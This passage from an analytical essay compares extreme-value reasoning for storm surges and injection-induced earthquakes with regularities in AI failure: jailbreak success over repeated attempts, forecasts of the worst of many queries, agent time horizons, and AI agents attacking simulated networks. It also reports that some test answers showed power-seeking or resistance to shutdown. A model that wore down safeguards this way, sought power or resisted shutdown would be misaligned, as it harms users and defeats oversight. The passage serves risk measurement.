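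In shallow water, the slope is not exactly one. Wind piles water against the shore until the tilt of the sea surface balances the force of the wind. The same wind supports a smaller tilt in deeper water, so the wind-driven part of a surge is roughly proportional to one over the depth. Suppose wind raises a surge of 2 metres over water 10 metres deep. If the sea were 50 centimetres higher, the surge would be about 1.9 metres, so the flood would peak about 40 centimetres higher instead of 50. Tides change too, because depth affects how fast the tidal wave travels and how much friction slows it.

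Storms may also change. Hunter assumes that the statistics of storm tides relative to mean sea level stay fixed, as do most projections of flood risk. *Underestimated risks of future storm surge extremes* fitted non-stationary models to long tide-gauge records and found that this assumption does not always hold. *Observations reveal changing coastal storm extremes around the United States* (2025) found trends in surges between 1950 and 2020 that were in places comparable to the rise in mean sea level. An analyst can add such a trend as a second term and keep the slope of one for mean sea level. Sea level also has to be measured relative to the land, which is sinking on some coasts. Although it needs these corrections, sea level is a better covariate than temperature is for rain, because its slope requires no assumption about humidity or updraughts.

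### A bound from the volume of injected fluid

Engineers inject fluid underground to fracture rock for gas, to dispose of wastewater and to create geothermal reservoirs. The fluid raises the pressure in the pores of the rock, which loosens the grip of friction on faults and can start earthquakes. Seismologists measure an earthquake by its seismic moment: the rock's shear modulus G (its stiffness against shearing) times the area of fault that slips times the average slip. Magnitude is a logarithm of the moment M₀, in newton-metres:

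M = (2/3) · log₁₀(M₀) − 6.07

One unit of magnitude is therefore a factor of about 32 in moment. McGarr (2014), in *Maximum magnitude earthquakes induced by fluid injection*, proposed that the volume of injected fluid, ΔV, limits the moment of the largest earthquake:

largest M₀ = G · ΔV

With G at 30 billion pascals, 10,000 cubic metres of fluid would allow a magnitude of up to 3.6, and each tenfold increase in volume would raise the limit by 0.67. McGarr derived this limit for brittle, saturated rock where the earthquakes stay within the region weakened by the injection. The case histories available at the time were consistent with the bound, but McGarr cautioned against treating it as an absolute physical limit.

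In theory, injected volume looks like an excellent covariate. The slope comes from mechanics, and operators both measure and choose the volume, whereas nobody can choose next century's temperature.

### More earthquakes, and so a larger largest one

Van der Elst, Page and colleagues (2016), in *Induced earthquake magnitudes are as large as (statistically) expected*, offered a different explanation for the same data. Earthquake sizes generally follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which the number of earthquakes falls by a factor of 10^b with each unit of magnitude. The constant b is usually near one. If N earthquakes exceed some small magnitude M_c, the most likely size of the largest is

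M_max = M_c + (1/b) · log₁₀(N)

With b equal to one, 1,000 earthquakes above magnitude 1 should include one of about magnitude 4, and 10,000 should include one of about magnitude 5. If twice the fluid causes twice as many earthquakes, the largest one grows with the logarithm of the volume, although the volume has no influence on the size of any single earthquake. McGarr's bound also grows with the logarithm of the volume, so a plot of largest magnitude against volume can hardly separate the two ideas. The table gives five of the sites that van der Elst and colleagues analysed, with the volume injected by the time of the largest earthquake. (They round 6.07 to 6, which raises the bound by less than 0.1.)

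| Site | Volume (m³) | Largest magnitude | McGarr's bound | Expected from earlier earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, Switzerland | 12,000 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Guy, Arkansas | 410,000 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Rocky Mountain Arsenal, Colorado | 620,000 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Paradox Valley, Colorado | 2.7 million | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Prague, Oklahoma | 6.7 million | 5.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The earthquakes in Colorado and Oklahoma that exceeded the bound do not refute it, because the catalogues use several magnitude scales. Van der Elst and colleagues instead tested three predictions of their explanation.

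First, the number of earlier earthquakes should predict the size of the largest. It did, within the wide scatter expected from chance. The largest should fall between 0.5 below and 1.3 above the most likely value nine times in ten. Second, the largest earthquake should be equally likely to come at any point in a sequence, whereas under a bound that grows with volume it should tend to come late. It came in the later half in 13 of 22 cases, which is consistent with chance, and the slight excess disappeared when the four sites where operators had stopped injecting because of a large earthquake were excluded. Third, the number of earthquakes should be proportional to the volume. The best-fitting power of volume was 0.96, very close to one.

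The second test is weak because it has so few sequences, and none of the three tests rules out a bound that earthquakes seldom reach. For a typical site, the statistical formula predicts earthquakes above McGarr's bound only at injected volumes above about 30 million cubic metres and magnitudes above about 6. Few projects inject that much fluid into one connected volume of rock.

The slope in the statistical account, b, is also uncertain because it varies. Northern Oklahoma had more than 300 earthquakes of at least magnitude 3.5 between the start of 2014 and the time of the study. The largest should have been about magnitude 5.0 given the observed b of about 1.7, or about 6.0 if b were one. It was 5.1. Like σ on the coast, b has to be estimated from the local record, but a catalogue of small earthquakes provides far more data than a list of yearly maxima.

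### Pohang

On 15 November 2017 an earthquake of magnitude 5.4 or 5.5 damaged the South Korean city of Pohang, near a geothermal project. Ellsworth, Giardini and colleagues (2019), in *Triggering of the Pohang, Korea, Earthquake (Mw 5.5)*, concluded that high-pressure injection into one of the project's two wells had activated a previously unmapped fault.

The operator had injected very little fluid, an average of about 10 cubic metres a day over some 600 days, or around 6,000 cubic metres in total (McGarr and Majer, 2023, *The 2017 Pohang, South Korea, Mw 5.4 main shock*). The bound for that volume is magnitude 3.4. A magnitude 5.4 earthquake has about 900 times the moment the bound allows, and would have required more than five million cubic metres.

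McGarr and Majer deny that the Pohang earthquake is a counterexample. The bound covers earthquakes confined to the rock that injection has weakened. A triggered earthquake starts there but continues along a fault, releasing built-up tectonic strain. They argue that the Pohang earthquake was either triggered or natural, and note that a natural earthquake of the same magnitude had struck 40 kilometres to the south 14 months earlier. Until early November 2017, the earthquakes at the project had stayed within the bound.

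The reply is consistent with the derivation, which did assume confinement. The earthquake's size supports it, and so do the aftershocks, which spread over a much larger area than the injection had pressurized. But the reply leaves the bound of little use for planning. An operator who relied on the bound in 2017 would have prepared for magnitude 3.4, with no way of knowing that it would not apply to the next earthquake.

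Pohang is awkward for the statistical explanation as well. At a site of typical productivity, with b equal to one, 6,000 cubic metres of fluid has roughly a 1 in 1,300 chance of causing an earthquake of magnitude 5.4 or more. Pohang may have been that rare draw among many projects, or its fault may have been unusually close to failure. Yu, Eijsink and colleagues, in *Role of critical stress in quantifying the magnitude of fluid-injection triggered earthquakes*, build the second possibility into McGarr's formula on the basis of laboratory experiments:

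M₀ = [c/(1 − c)] · G · ΔV

Here c is the share of the stress needed for failure that the fault already carries. At c = 0.5 the formula reduces to McGarr's. At 0.9 it gives nine times the moment, and at 0.999 about a thousand times, enough to account for the Pohang earthquake. The revised relation may well be right, but an operator can hardly use it without measuring c to a fraction of a percent on a fault that may not be mapped.

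### When volume does set a limit

Recent work suggests that both sides are right, but for different rock. Schultz (2024), in *Inferring maximum magnitudes from the ordered sequence of large earthquakes*, developed a test for an upper limit on magnitude, based on the jumps in magnitude from one record-breaking earthquake to the next. If there is no limit, the jumps have the same distribution as the magnitudes measured from M_c. If there is one, large jumps become impossible as the records approach it.

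*The bound growth of induced earthquakes could de-risk hydraulic fracturing* (Schultz, Lanza and colleagues) applied the test to four projects. At a geothermal well near Helsinki (18,200 cubic metres, largest magnitude 1.9) and a British shale gas well (4,200 cubic metres, magnitude 1.6), growth was bounded throughout. At the Utah FORGE geothermal site and a second British well, growth was bounded in the early stages but not in later ones. The second British well received the least fluid of the four, 2,500 cubic metres, but produced the largest earthquake, of magnitude 2.9. The likely explanation for the change is that the fluid first opened new fractures, whose size depends on the volume injected, and then reached an existing fault. Experiments in underground laboratories, where instruments surround the rock, support this. *Interpreting the cause of bound earthquakes at underground injection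 experiments* (Schultz, Villiger and colleagues, 2026) found that bounded sequences tended to occur in intact rock and unbounded ones where the fractures met relatively large existing faults.

The volume formula can also greatly overestimate the largest magnitude. In the southern Delaware Basin of Texas, companies have injected more than a billion cubic metres of wastewater, for which McGarr's formula gives a limit of magnitude 6.4. Verdon and Schultz (2026), in *Induced Earthquakes in the Southern Delaware Basin, Texas*, found strong evidence that magnitudes there do not exceed about 4.0. They attribute this to the faults, which are many kilometres long but typically no more than a kilometre from top to bottom. Volume therefore fails as a general covariate for the largest earthquake, even though the formula's slope came from mechanics. The slope holds only in some rock, and geologists often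 cannot tell beforehand whether it will hold at a given site.

### Larger events or more events

A covariate can raise the largest event in two ways: by making each event larger, as sea level does, or by producing more events of the same sizes, as injected fluid seems to do on existing faults. It may be impossible to tell which from the maxima alone. When sizes have an exponential tail, as magnitudes do, the largest of many follows a Gumbel distribution, and multiplying the number of events by k shifts its location by σ · ln(k) without changing its scale, σ. Making every event larger by that amount has the same effect. At Fremantle, a 20-centimetre rise in sea level would produce the same distribution of yearly maxima as 5.3 times as many storm tides. If the tail is heavier or lighter, having more events also changes the scale, but a suitable change in the size of each event can have the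 same effect.

Data on smaller events can show whether the rate or the sizes have changed. The rate has changed if ten times as many earthquakes occur at every magnitude, while the sizes have changed if the same number occur but all are larger. Van der Elst and colleagues could test their explanation only because they had whole catalogues, including the smaller earthquakes.

The difference matters most when an analyst extrapolates towards a physical limit. More earthquakes on the shallow Texas faults would produce magnitudes near 4 more often without exceeding the limit, whereas a process that enlarged every rupture would raise the limit. The difference also affects how much an operator gains by injecting less fluid. At a site where fluid controls only the number of earthquakes, halving the injected volume halves the chance of a large one but lowers the most likely maximum magnitude by only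 0.3 when b is one. The same distinction applies to an AI system, whose worst answer can become worse simply because people send it more queries.

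## Regularities in AI failure that can be derived

Unlike the CC rate, most regularities in AI are empirical trends whose slopes are fitted to data. A few start from a stated mechanism. They describe how successes or failures add up over repeated attempts at one problem, over many different queries, and over the length of a task.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

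1 − (1 − p)^k

The same formula applies to misuse, where a "success" is a response that the model's safeguards should have prevented. If a prompt gets past the safeguards once in 1,000 attempts, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who sends it 5,000 times has a 99 percent chance.

The chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. Yet averages over many problems improve much more slowly. In 2024, Bradley Brown and co-workers gave language models many attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems, and found that

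−ln(average success) ≈ a · k^(−b)

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by the same factor. John Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern that year for prompts meant to bypass safeguards.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the discrepancy. They reexamined both datasets, which covered the Pythia models of 2023 on 128 mathematics problems, and versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 on 159 harmful prompts. On every problem and prompt, failure fell exponentially, as the formula requires. The power law appeared only in the average, because p varies so much from problem to problem.

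Their theorem concerns the hardest problems, those with p close to zero. Suppose the density of p across problems behaves like C · p^(b−1) near zero. Then for large k

−ln(average success) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The derivation is short. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so after many attempts only problems with p of around 1/k or less are still likely to be unsolved. The average failure rate is therefore close to the integral of C · p^(b−1) · e^(−kp), which equals C · Γ(b) · k^(−b). When failure is rare, it almost equals the negative logarithm of success. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density has this form near zero.

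For example, p might follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), so the exponent b equals α. With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the average p is 10 percent, but about 23 percent of problems have a p below 1 percent. The theorem predicts an average failure rate of 2.06/√k. The table compares this prediction with the exact average and with the failure rate for a single problem whose p is 10 percent.

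| Attempts | Average failure, exact | Average failure, power law | Failure on one problem with p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | 20% | 21% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 6.5% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 2.1% | practically zero |

In this example, the first attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time, but on problems where 100 attempts have already failed, the next one succeeds only 0.5 percent of the time. The average falls because the easy problems have been solved and only hard ones remain. Each problem's chance of success per attempt stays the same, though an observer who saw only the average might conclude that repetition becomes less effective.

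The steep slope of hourly rain in Germany arose from a changing mixture in a similar way. In both cases the aggregate slope comes from the mixture rather than from any single case, so it can change whenever the mixture does. The same model would have a different exponent on a benchmark with fewer very hard problems. Without the hard cases, average success can rise faster than any power law, as it did for Llama 3 8B in the safeguard data, where every harmful prompt got through within the permitted number of attempts.

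The theorem also implies limits to the power law. If the model has some chance of solving every problem in a set of 128, average failure must eventually fall exponentially, at the rate of the hardest problem. If it has no chance on some problems, average failure levels off at their share of the set. A finite test can't tell these two cases apart, because 1,000 failures in a row are unsurprising whether the success probability p is zero or one in 100,000.

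Schaeffer and colleagues turned the theorem into a forecasting method. They fit a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculate the exponent from it, instead of fitting a line to the average. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold. The method still extrapolates the shape of the distribution below the smallest success rate the test can measure and, like the theorem, it assumes that attempts are independent. This is reasonable for a program that sends the same prompt repeatedly, but not for a person who learns from each refusal.

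### The worst of many queries

A developer usually tests a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing it to people who will send billions. Most of those queries differ from each other, so the failure probability p for any one of them is a poor guide to the total risk. That risk depends on how large p becomes for the most dangerous queries in the much bigger sample.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem in extreme value theory. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to that query shows some unwanted behaviour. Even if no test response shows the behaviour, the probability for each query is usually above zero, and an analyst with access to the model can often calculate it without waiting for a failure. The elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, written p(n), is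 the counterpart of a return level, with queries in place of years.

Jones and colleagues transform each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that the upper tail of the scores behaves like that of a Gumbel distribution, whose shape is zero. The score then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

ψ(n) = A + B · ln(n)

Undoing the transformation gives

−ln p(n) = e^(−A) · n^(−B)

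Suppose the one-in-100 query in a test has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of about one in 32,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −6 to −4.5, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75. If that pattern continues, the forecast is about one in 2,400 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about one in 340 for the worst of 100,000. Extrapolating with the double logarithm keeps the probability below one, whereas a straight line through the logarithms themselves would give one in 30 at 100,000 queries, certainty at a million, and an impossible probability above one after that.

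To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a language model to generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous technical information. They measured the elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and in each model's untuned version. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each sample and compared this method with a log-normal one, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

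| Result for the worst query | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, which is useful for an extrapolation this long. But the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Longer tests improved accuracy. When the test had 900 queries and the forecast was for the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts came within a factor of ten.

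The advantage of modelling the tail was clearest when Jones and colleagues forecast how often a query would exceed a threshold that no test query had reached. The average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal method. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when each query gets a single answer. This chance can be high even if no query is especially dangerous. For example, a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, give a 63 percent chance of at least one.

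The method also worked without hostile users. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. Some answers involved seeking power or resisting shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. However, a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real task.

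All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This is the stationarity assumption again, applied to queries instead of storms, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when it fails. It could easily fail, because people who want to misuse a model adjust their prompts to it and ordinary users find new uses for it. More queries would then mean a different distribution as well as more draws, whereas injecting more fluid seems to produce more earthquakes with the same distribution of sizes. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast from live traffic, which would catch gradual shifts.

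The distance of the extrapolation is another concern. The test deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the samples, while a billion queries is a million times as many as 1,000 test queries. A shape parameter slightly different from zero would bend the line, and the error would grow with the distance, as it does for the 1000-year storm.

Theory therefore gives the form of this relation but not its slope. Analysts have to fit the slope to data, as they do in the attribution formula for rain, and here they fit it to ten data points per test. They have to estimate A and B again for each model and each unwanted behaviour.

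### The length of a task

AI agents work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. METR, a non-profit that tests them, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success, according to a curve fitted to its results.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a mechanism for the decline in success on longer tasks. If a task is a chain of steps, if any failed step ruins the whole, and if each minute of human working time carries the same risk of failure, then success decays like a radioactive element:

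success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50 percent horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work.

Once h is known, the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate without further data. The 80 percent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon. Of these regularities, this one comes closest to a fixed slope like the CC rate.

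If a model fails at a constant rate, its 80 percent horizon should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. This was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025. Its 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, which implies an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. The discrepancy was larger across models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and co-workers at METR, reports 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones.

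In February 2026 Ord withdrew the proposal. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

A shape κ of one gives a constant failure rate, and a smaller κ gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and every model's estimate was below one. The estimate for humans was about 0.37. This suggests that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later minute.

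The data support that reading less firmly than they seem to, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate in every task. Its 50 percent horizon is then about 3 hours, 4.5 times its 80 percent horizon of about 40 minutes. At 12 hours it still succeeds 30 percent of the time, whereas a single half-life of 3 hours would give 6 percent. The failure rate appears to fall because most successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

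METR's results show how large these differences are. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its even chance of success is therefore an average across these tasks, and few of them individually have a success rate near 50%.

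Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. METR fits a log-logistic curve, in which the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50 percent horizon. If β is at most one, which is true whenever the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve, and so can tasks with rising failure rates. In one simulation where every task had a constant failure rate, a Weibull fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had changed Ord's mind.

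Running each task more than once can separate these explanations. If a task has a constant failure rate, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same kind but twice as long. This remains true when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. In the example with two groups, two runs of a 3-hour task both succeed 39 percent of the time, as does a single run of a 6-hour task. The equivalent single task would be more than twice as long if the failure rate fell during a task, and less than twice as long if it rose.

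Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. The data did not clearly indicate a falling failure rate for any model. They indicated a rising rate for the five most capable models in the older of two data sets, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This result used only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together may share a technical fault that makes them fail or succeed together. In the newer data set, three of the five models with suitable pairs gave the same result. But when Zhao used all pairs and kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of ten models gave that result.

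Alfredo Merlet Echavarría provides similar evidence in another 2026 analysis that Zhao cites. He found that the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If the failure rate were constant in every task, that length would be four times shorter.

A failure rate could rise because an agent builds on its earlier mistakes, or because the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving agents the same task at several lengths. There is already evidence that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the failure rate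 were constant, the success rate of an agent with a 30-minute horizon should fall from 95 to 50 percent over that range.

The choice of curve matters more as horizons grow. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR's task set contained few long tasks. METR has since enlarged the set. In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The next table shows what a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would imply for higher success rates.

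| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 7 hours | 8 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes |

The three curves agree at 50 percent by construction, but they differ by a factor of about two at 80 percent and by a factor of 17 at 99 percent, which many uses would require. METR (2026) estimates that direct measurement at that level would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with well under one percent of them faulty.

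The horizons are also less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

### Exposure and capability

Each of these relations contains one quantity that measures exposure, meaning how much people use a system, and others that depend on the system itself.

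| Relation | Exposure | Depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Number of attempts, k | Success chance p and its spread across problems |
| Worst of many queries | Number of queries, n | Upper tail of the elicitation probabilities |
| Task length | Length of the task, t | Horizon h and the shape of the curve |

Exposure, the number of queries a model receives, comes close to being a physical covariate. A developer can count queries and project their growth without waiting for failures, and the arithmetic of independent events gives the slope relating failures to queries. If one response in ten million is dangerous and people send a million queries a day, the developer should expect a dangerous response about every ten days. If traffic doubles and the mix of queries stays the same, it should expect one about every five days.

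None of the three mechanisms gives a slope for capability. A new model may have a lower elicitation probability because its safeguards are better, or a higher one because it can supply information that its predecessor did not have. The formulas take the new value as an input and do not predict it. The steady doubling of the time horizon is a capability trend, but it is fitted to release dates, like a straight line through annual rainfall maxima. Ord's formula relates one model's horizons at different success rates and does not explain why the next model's horizon should be longer.

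Capability and exposure also tend to grow together, since people give longer tasks to an agent that can handle them. If the horizon doubles and users double the length of their tasks in response, t/h stays the same, and so does the share of tasks that fail under a constant failure rate. Someone who tracked only that share would miss that each failure now spoils twice as much work.

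## From AI capability to harm

Cyberattack is the closest AI parallel to the chain from temperature to vapour, rain and floods. A model's skill at breaking into computers is the capability. Software flaws provide the opportunity, as vapour does for a storm. The attacks are the hazard, and the victims' losses are the harm. Researchers have measured the capability much better than the harm.

### Break-ins on simulated networks

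The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures AI capability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to take over step by step. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed an average of 9.8.

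More computing also increased the number of steps completed, which grew with the logarithm of the tokens used. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised it by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59 percent, it would complete about 15.6 steps with the larger budget, and each doubling of the budget would add about 1.7 steps.

However, an attacker may need to complete every step in the chain, and the chance of doing so can change much faster than the average number of steps completed. The table assumes that every step has the same chance of success and that the attack ends at the first failure.

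| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 31.5 | 97% |

From the first row to the third, the average number of steps triples, but the chance of a complete takeover rises more than twentyfold. A steady increase in the average number of steps can therefore produce a sudden jump in successful attacks, and there is no fixed percentage by which attacks increase per step.

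The 2026 results contain such a jump. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate network. The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 successes in 12 runs, the fastest of which took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing. That record is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent.

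Capability has also grown quickly on shorter, separate tasks. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures this with an 80 percent time horizon, as METR does for software tasks. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, which multiplies it by 2.8 over a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies it by 5.9. The next two models it tested were well above even the faster trend. The institute says its fitted curve is not a prediction or a fixed law.

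None of these tests measures the chance of an AI agent breaking into a real company. The AI Security Institute states that its time horizons and early ranges do not show how capability will carry over to defended systems. The early ranges had no defences, and the agents started with access to the network. Zero Energy partly addresses these limitations, but the institute switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was watching. According to Thesis9, a set-up error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

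Active defence could matter a great deal. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), published in June, found that models were far from reliable at carrying out whole attacks, and that they left warning signals when defences were active. The December results supersede the first finding, at least on an unmonitored network, but do not address the second. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests include active defenders for this reason.

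### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

Attackers often get in through software flaws. Between January and mid-November 2026, the bodies that assign numbers to newly found flaws recorded more than 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, takes this count from the US security company VulnCheck, which credits AI with helping researchers find most of these flaws.

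If attackers exploited a constant share of recorded flaws, that share would serve the same purpose as constant relative humidity in rainfall scaling, and an analyst could multiply it by the projected number of flaws. VulnCheck catalogues flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number of flaws published in those months.

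But the share has not been constant. It peaked at 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9 percent for the first half of 2025. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, published flaws increased by 45 percent and newly exploited ones by 10 percent. The calculation is the same as the one for vapour:

growth in exploited flaws = growth in published flaws × change in the exploited share

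1.10 = 1.45 × 0.76

The share therefore fell by about a quarter in six months. If relative humidity fell by the same proportion, it would more than cancel the extra water vapour from three degrees of warming.

Relative humidity also stays nearly constant for a physical reason, and no comparable reason is known for the exploited share. The counts better fit the explanation that attackers have more flaws than they can use. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much as in 2024 and 2025, although far more flaws were available. Attackers' time, skill or choice of profitable targets may limit how many they exploit, as the atmosphere's energy budget limits average rain even when there is more vapour. If so, doubling the number of recorded flaws would increase the hazard only slightly, but AI that saves attackers time could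 increase it a lot.

Flaws found by AI look ordinary in this respect. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.2 percent.

### What the counts leave out

The 1.4 percent is a ratio of two separate counts, because a flaw first exploited in 2026 may have been published years earlier. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 flaws first seen exploited in 2025, equal to about 1.8 percent of the roughly 48,000 new flaws that year. But VulnCheck's yearly report on exploits (2026) puts the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 at barely one percent.

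Reporting practices affect the counts of both published and exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organizations may now assign numbers to flaws. The number of published flaws can therefore rise without any change in software or attackers. Garrity links a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to companies that began numbering flaws in WordPress plugins on a large scale.

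The share of flaws recorded as exploited also depends on who is monitoring them. Empirical Security's *The KEV Paradox* reports that the company had observed exploitation of more than 17,000 flaws when the US government's catalogue listed 1,477. It observed exploitation of about 6 percent of all published flaws. In November 2026, attackers began exploiting flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, within a day of their publication. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) records attacks on eight flaws, none of which the government had added to its catalogue by early December.

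Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities vary just as much. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Both findings indicate that attackers are fast, but an analyst could not use the figures interchangeably.

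A more basic problem is that discovery does not create a flaw. The flaw was in the software already, and finding it can lead to a repair or an attack. What helps attackers is the stock of known flaws that users have not yet patched. If this stock is steady, then

open flaws = newly known flaws per month × average months until users install a fix

If 1,000 new flaws are found each month and each takes three months to fix, 3,000 are open at any time. If AI doubles the rate of discovery and halves the time to a fix, that number stays at 3,000. But if developers can repair only 1,000 a month, doubling the rate of discovery means the number of open flaws keeps growing by 1,000 a month.

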